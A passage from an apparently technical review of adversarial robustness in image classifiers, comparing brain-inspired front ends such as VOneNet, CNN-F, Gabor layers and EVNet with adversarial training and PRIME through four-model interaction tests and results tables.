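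Their best network reached 74% under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. Training used 300 million different artificial images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, at least 350 times the computation needed to train an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The network's task had only ten classes and used images 32 pixels wide.

The fitted formula levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as the 74% network used, so more computation alone will not reach it. The estimate extends the curve far beyond its data, and a better training method could change the curve.

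Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers to images that the attack has changed. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some attacked images that had fooled their best network and estimated that about 10% of all the attacked test images no longer fit their original labels. If so, such images account for nearly two fifths of the network's 26% error rate. This is stronger evidence for Fort's doubts about the 8/255 budget than his two images, though the human study was also small. Perturbations made against robust networks change what people see more often than those made against ordinary networks, so the share of images that no longer fit their labels also depends on which network is attacked.

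On ImageNet, larger networks can recover the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, as the transformer at the top of the 2024 leaderboard copy does. The doubled-width ResNet-50 from the 2020 collection reaches 75.8% after adversarial training at 0.5/255, the same as a normally trained ResNet-50 of standard width. But it needs nearly three times as much computation per image, a larger increase than VOneNet's 37%.

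## Experiments that combine the two approaches

A V1 front end changes a network's first stage and adversarial training changes its training data, so a developer could use both. Dapello and colleagues suggested combining VOneNet with training-based defenses but did not test this. The direct tests described here combined adversarial training with two other brain-inspired designs, a feedback network and a set of learned Gabor filters, and used only small images. On ImageNet, Piper and colleagues combined V1 front ends with PRIME, which trains a network on randomly distorted images rather than adversarial ones.

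### The four models a test needs

A full test needs four versions of one network: one with neither defense, one with each defense alone, and one with both. All four have to face the same attacks at the same budgets. Comparing the combined network with the adversarially trained one shows whether the addition is worthwhile. An interaction term shows whether the two defenses help or hinder each other:

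> interaction = both − brain-inspired only − adversarial training only + neither

An interaction of zero means that the gains in accuracy add up exactly.

Combining a brain-inspired front end with adversarial training would multiply their gains if each separately reduces the network's sensitivity. For example, if the front end alone lets a network withstand perturbations four times as large, and training alone 16 times as large, the two together would let it withstand perturbations 64 times as large. If both defenses remove the same weakness, the combined network would do no better than one with only the stronger defense.

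Even if combining two defenses multiplies the perturbation size a model can withstand, their accuracy gains don't simply add, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The table below shows one invented robustness curve shifted by factors of 4, 16 and 64, ignoring any loss of clean accuracy.

| L∞ budget | Neither | Brain-inspired | Adversarial training | Both, multiplying | Both, saturating | Interaction, multiplying | Interaction, saturating |
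|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 23% | 60% | 71% | 74% | 71% | −34 | −37 |
| 1/255 | 0% | 23% | 60% | 71% | 60% | −12 | −23 |
| 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 23% | 60% | 23% | +37 | 0 |

The two predictions differ by only three points at a budget of 1/1020, where both give a strongly negative interaction, but by 37 points at 4/255. A negative interaction at small budgets is therefore weak evidence that two defenses overlap, and a useful test needs to include a budget at which each defense alone does poorly.

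Dapello and colleagues found that two parts of VOneNet, its V1 features (the filters and cells) and its noise, improve robustness by more together than the sum of their separate gains. They averaged accuracy under small attacks with accuracy on corruptions. Plain ResNet-50 scored 27.6%, VOneNet without noise about 31.0%, and the complete VOneNet 45.6%, so noise added 14.6 points when the V1 features were present. They report that the features more than double the noise's contribution, so noise alone must add less than 7.3 points. Combining the two therefore adds at least 7.3 points beyond their separate gains.

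### Feedback with adversarial training

CNN-F uses feedback to repeatedly compare an image's features with those generated from the network's own prediction. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained a 40-layer WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) on CIFAR-10, once without feedback and once with two rounds of it. They generated the adversarial training images with seven PGD steps against the first forward pass.

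The tests also included two attacks that don't need gradients from CNN-F. SPSA estimates the gradient by measuring how random changes to the image affect the loss, and a transfer attack reuses perturbations made for the network without feedback. CNN-F's prediction can come from its last round or from the average of all rounds. Each score is a mean over three training runs.

| Attack at 8/255 | No feedback | CNN-F, last round | CNN-F, average |
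|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| PGD on the first output | 42.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| PGD on the final output | 42.3% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| SPSA on the first output | 66.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| SPSA on the final output | 66.6% | 51.5% | 58.8% |
| Transfer | – | 66.2% | 67.1% |

Adding feedback to adversarial training raises the network's lowest score by about 6.5 points, with nearly the same clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, with one round of feedback and an attack budget of 0.1 (about 26 grey levels), feedback improved on 77.1% by 1.3 points for the last round and 2.5 points for the average.

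The SPSA scores are a reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 gain. On the network without feedback, PGD lowers accuracy 24 points further than SPSA does, because PGD uses exact gradients and SPSA only estimates them. On CNN-F's final output, PGD's advantage is only two to four points. Aiming at the final output instead of the first makes SPSA 13 to 17 points stronger but PGD slightly weaker. Poor gradients through the feedback loop are the probable reason, as Huang and colleagues suspected. If an attacker with good gradients had the same 24-point advantage over SPSA on CNN-F, accuracy would fall to about 27% for the last round and 35% for the average, both below the 42.3% of the network without feedback. This extrapolation is rough, but the gap is wide enough that 48.9% should not count as worst-case accuracy until someone attacks the whole loop successfully.

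CNN-F also differed from the ordinary network in its training loss, which covered errors on clean as well as adversarial images and included an extra term that pulled the features CNN-F generated from an attacked image towards those of the clean original. Without a control that adds a similar feature-matching term to an ordinary network's loss, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from feedback and how much from the loss.

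Huang and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 scores for networks trained without adversarial images, so two of the four models needed to compare the separate and combined effects of CNN-F and adversarial training are missing. Assuming the plain network would score zero at a perturbation size of 8/255, the combined gain would exceed the sum of the separate gains only if CNN-F without adversarial training scored below about 6.5%.

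### Gabor layers with adversarial training

In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019) replaced up to three early layers of standard networks with layers of Gabor filters. Unlike the VOneBlock, these layers learn the filters' stripe width, size and phase during training, and have no complex cells or noise. Each set of learned values produces filters at several evenly spaced rotations. The network applies each filter to one input channel at a time, and a small trained layer then mixes the rectified responses.

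They also derived an upper limit on how much such a filter can magnify a change in its input, known as a Lipschitz constant. The limit falls quickly as a parameter σ grows and the filter becomes narrower, so they rewarded large values of σ during training:

> loss = classification loss − β · (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The constant β sets the strength of the reward. Because σ could grow without limit, a second version of the loss uses a function of σ that levels off. Both versions directly reduce the sensitivity of the early layers, but later layers can still magnify any perturbation that gets through.

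Pérez and colleagues used the "free" method of adversarial training at 8/255, repeating each batch eight times. They attacked with 200 PGD steps from ten random starting points. They report scores for all four cells for three network-dataset pairs. VGG16 and AlexNet are older convolutional networks. The Gabor columns include the reward for large σ.

| Network and dataset | Neither | Gabor layers | Adversarial training | Both | Interaction |
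|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 23.6% | 30.7% | 42.0% | 44.0% | −5.0 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.8% | 7.9% | 13.5% | 13.6% | −2.9 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 18.5% | 26.6% | 18.5% | 19.4% | −7.3 |

All three interactions are negative, but this is weak evidence of saturation because the scores without adversarial training are implausibly high. Su and Kempe note that most convolutional networks have zero accuracy at 8/255, yet the undefended VGG16 scores 18.5% on CIFAR-100, exactly as much as its adversarially trained version. The undefended AlexNet scores 4.8% at 8/255 and 5.4% at 16/255. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so an effective attack could not do worse with it, and PGD probably stalled on some images.

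If the undefended VGG16 and its Gabor version both truly score near zero on CIFAR-10, correcting their scores would change the interaction from −5 to about +2. The four cells therefore can't show whether Gabor layers and adversarial training overlap.

The gain over adversarial training alone, which doesn't depend on the doubtful cells, is 2.1, 0.1 and 0.9 points in the three rows. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10 it is 2.9 points, with accuracy rising from 19.2% to 22.2%. Pérez and colleagues conclude that the two approaches are orthogonal, but the gains are small and reported without any measure of variation between training runs, so they hardly establish that. The main text also gives no clean accuracy for the adversarially trained networks. Without adversarial training, Gabor layers lower VGG16's clean accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100.

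Combining adversarial training with either CNN-F or Gabor networks beat adversarial training alone at 8/255 under the attacks their developers chose. These experiments did not test either network type against AutoAttack, so it is unknown whether the combinations would also do better under that attack. Neither paper reports a combined model at 4/255.

### V1 front ends with PRIME

PRIME is a form of data augmentation designed to make models robust to common corruptions. It draws random transformations from a broad distribution and applies them to the training images while keeping the object recognizable. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't search for the change that would most increase the model's error, so combining a front end with PRIME can't show how the front end would interact with adversarial training.

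It does provide complete sets of four models on ImageNet, with three training runs each. In the table, attack accuracy is the mean over the twelve budgets that Piper and colleagues used.

| Front end and test | Neither | PRIME | Front end | Both | Sum of gains predicts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVNet, attacks | 8.3% | 14.3% | 28.3% | 30.7% | 34.3% | −3.6 |
| EVNet, corruptions | 39.1% | 52.6% | 41.9% | 53.2% | 55.4% | −2.2 |
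| EVNet, domain shifts | 33.3% | 42.8% | 38.1% | 44.2% | 47.6% | −3.4 |
| EVNet, clean images | 75.4% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 71.0% | +1.0 |
| VOneNet, attacks | 8.3% | 14.3% | 26.1% | 28.7% | 32.1% | −3.4 |
| VOneNet, corruptions | 39.1% | 52.6% | 40.4% | 53.4% | 53.9% | −0.5 |
| VOneNet, domain shifts | 33.3% | 42.8% | 37.1% | 44.3% | 46.6% | −2.3 |
| VOneNet, clean images | 75.4% | 76.0% | 72.9% | 74.0% | 73.5% | +0.5 |

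Piper and colleagues describe the improvements as additive. By this measure they fall short of that on attacks, corruptions and domain shifts. For EVNet under attack, the calculation is 8.3 + 6.0 + 20.0 = 34.3%, compared with a measured 30.7%. The scores of the combined network vary by only 0.8 points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. (The plain network's corruption mean is 38.8% in one of their tables and 39.1% in another. Using the lower figure would make the shortfall on corruptions 2.5 points.)

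PRIME's smaller gain under attack on EVNet than on plain ResNet-50 may be only a ceiling effect. PRIME adds a total of 72 points to ResNet-50 across the twelve budgets. If most of that gain came at the smallest budget in each norm, where the plain network scores between 23% and 37%, EVNet would have little room for the same improvement, because it already scores 63 to 65% there and its clean accuracy with PRIME is 72.0%. Raising EVNet's scores at those budgets to 72.0% would increase its twelve-budget mean by only 2.0 points, close to the 2.4 that PRIME adds.

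Front ends add little robustness to corruptions when the network is already trained with PRIME. EVNet improves the plain network by 2.8 points but the PRIME network by only 0.6, and VOneNet's gain falls from 1.3 points to 0.8, so EVNet also loses its lead over VOneNet. PRIME probably teaches the network to handle many of the same corruptions that the front ends help with.

Combining EVNet with PRIME still has advantages. The combination scores 6.2 points higher than PRIME alone on the three-part Robustness Score, and about 5.5 of those points come from better robustness to attacks. Adding PRIME also recovers 1.6 of the 5.0 points of clean accuracy that EVNet loses.

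EVNet with PRIME comes within 0.6 points of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in mean accuracy under attack (30.7% against 31.3%), and its accuracy is 9.6 points higher on clean images and 20.7 points higher on corrupted ones. But the mean under attack depends heavily on accuracy at small perturbations. EVNet without PRIME has only 3.0% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and we can't tell from the mean how much of the small gain from PRIME comes at that budget.

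### The missing test of a V1 front end

Dapello and colleagues, Piper and colleagues, and Su and Kempe all compared V1 front ends with adversarial training, but none of them reports combining the two. No published test seems to compare all four models: one with neither defense, one with only the front end, one with only adversarial training, and one with both.

Su and Kempe's CIFAR-10 experiment comes closest to testing the combination, because it uses the same small network throughout. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, accuracy is 0% for the plain network, 9.5% for the V1 version and 31.5% for the adversarially trained version. The experiment lacks a fourth model that combines both defenses. That model would score 41.0% if the two gains simply added, or 31.5% if the V1 version's gain disappeared once the network was adversarially trained. Training it would take little compute because the network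 is so small.

On ImageNet, the predictions differ even more. VOneNet shifts ResNet-50's robustness curve by a factor of about four. If it did the same to the adversarially trained network, the combined model's accuracy at 4/255 would equal that network's accuracy at 1/255, or roughly 54% on the earlier straight-line estimate. If the gains saturated instead, accuracy at 4/255 would stay at about 29%. Full multiplication is unlikely, because the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the leaderboard copy reaches only 34.96%. But even a further shift by a factor of 1.5 would give about 40%. Any loss of clean accuracy would reduce these figures.

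There is some reason to expect the benefits of the two approaches to overlap. The VOneBlock explains 37.5% of the variation in recordings from macaque V1, which is in the middle of the range for the adversarially trained networks that Dapello and colleagues tested. If both kinds of network were robust because they resemble V1, adding a VOneBlock to an adversarially trained network would help little. But resemblance to V1 can't be the whole explanation, because VOneNet explains the recordings about equally well with and without its noise, which provides most of its protection against attacks.

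The two approaches more plausibly overlap in the later layers. VOneNet's noise works largely by training these layers to ignore small changes, which adversarial training does more directly. The front end helps about equally in the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, but L∞ adversarial training leaves a network weak against large L2 and L1 perturbations, so the front end may have more to add in those two norms. A four-model test should therefore include norms that the adversarial training did not use.

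The amount of computation required may be one reason the experiment is missing. With noise in the front end, the training attacks also need good gradient estimates. Three attack steps with ten averaged gradients each require 30 gradient computations per training step. By the earlier formula, this takes about 21 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with three times for a network without noise, and the front end adds its own computation. Using a single gradient per attack step would avoid the extra gradient computations, but the network would then train against weaker attacks and might learn less from them.
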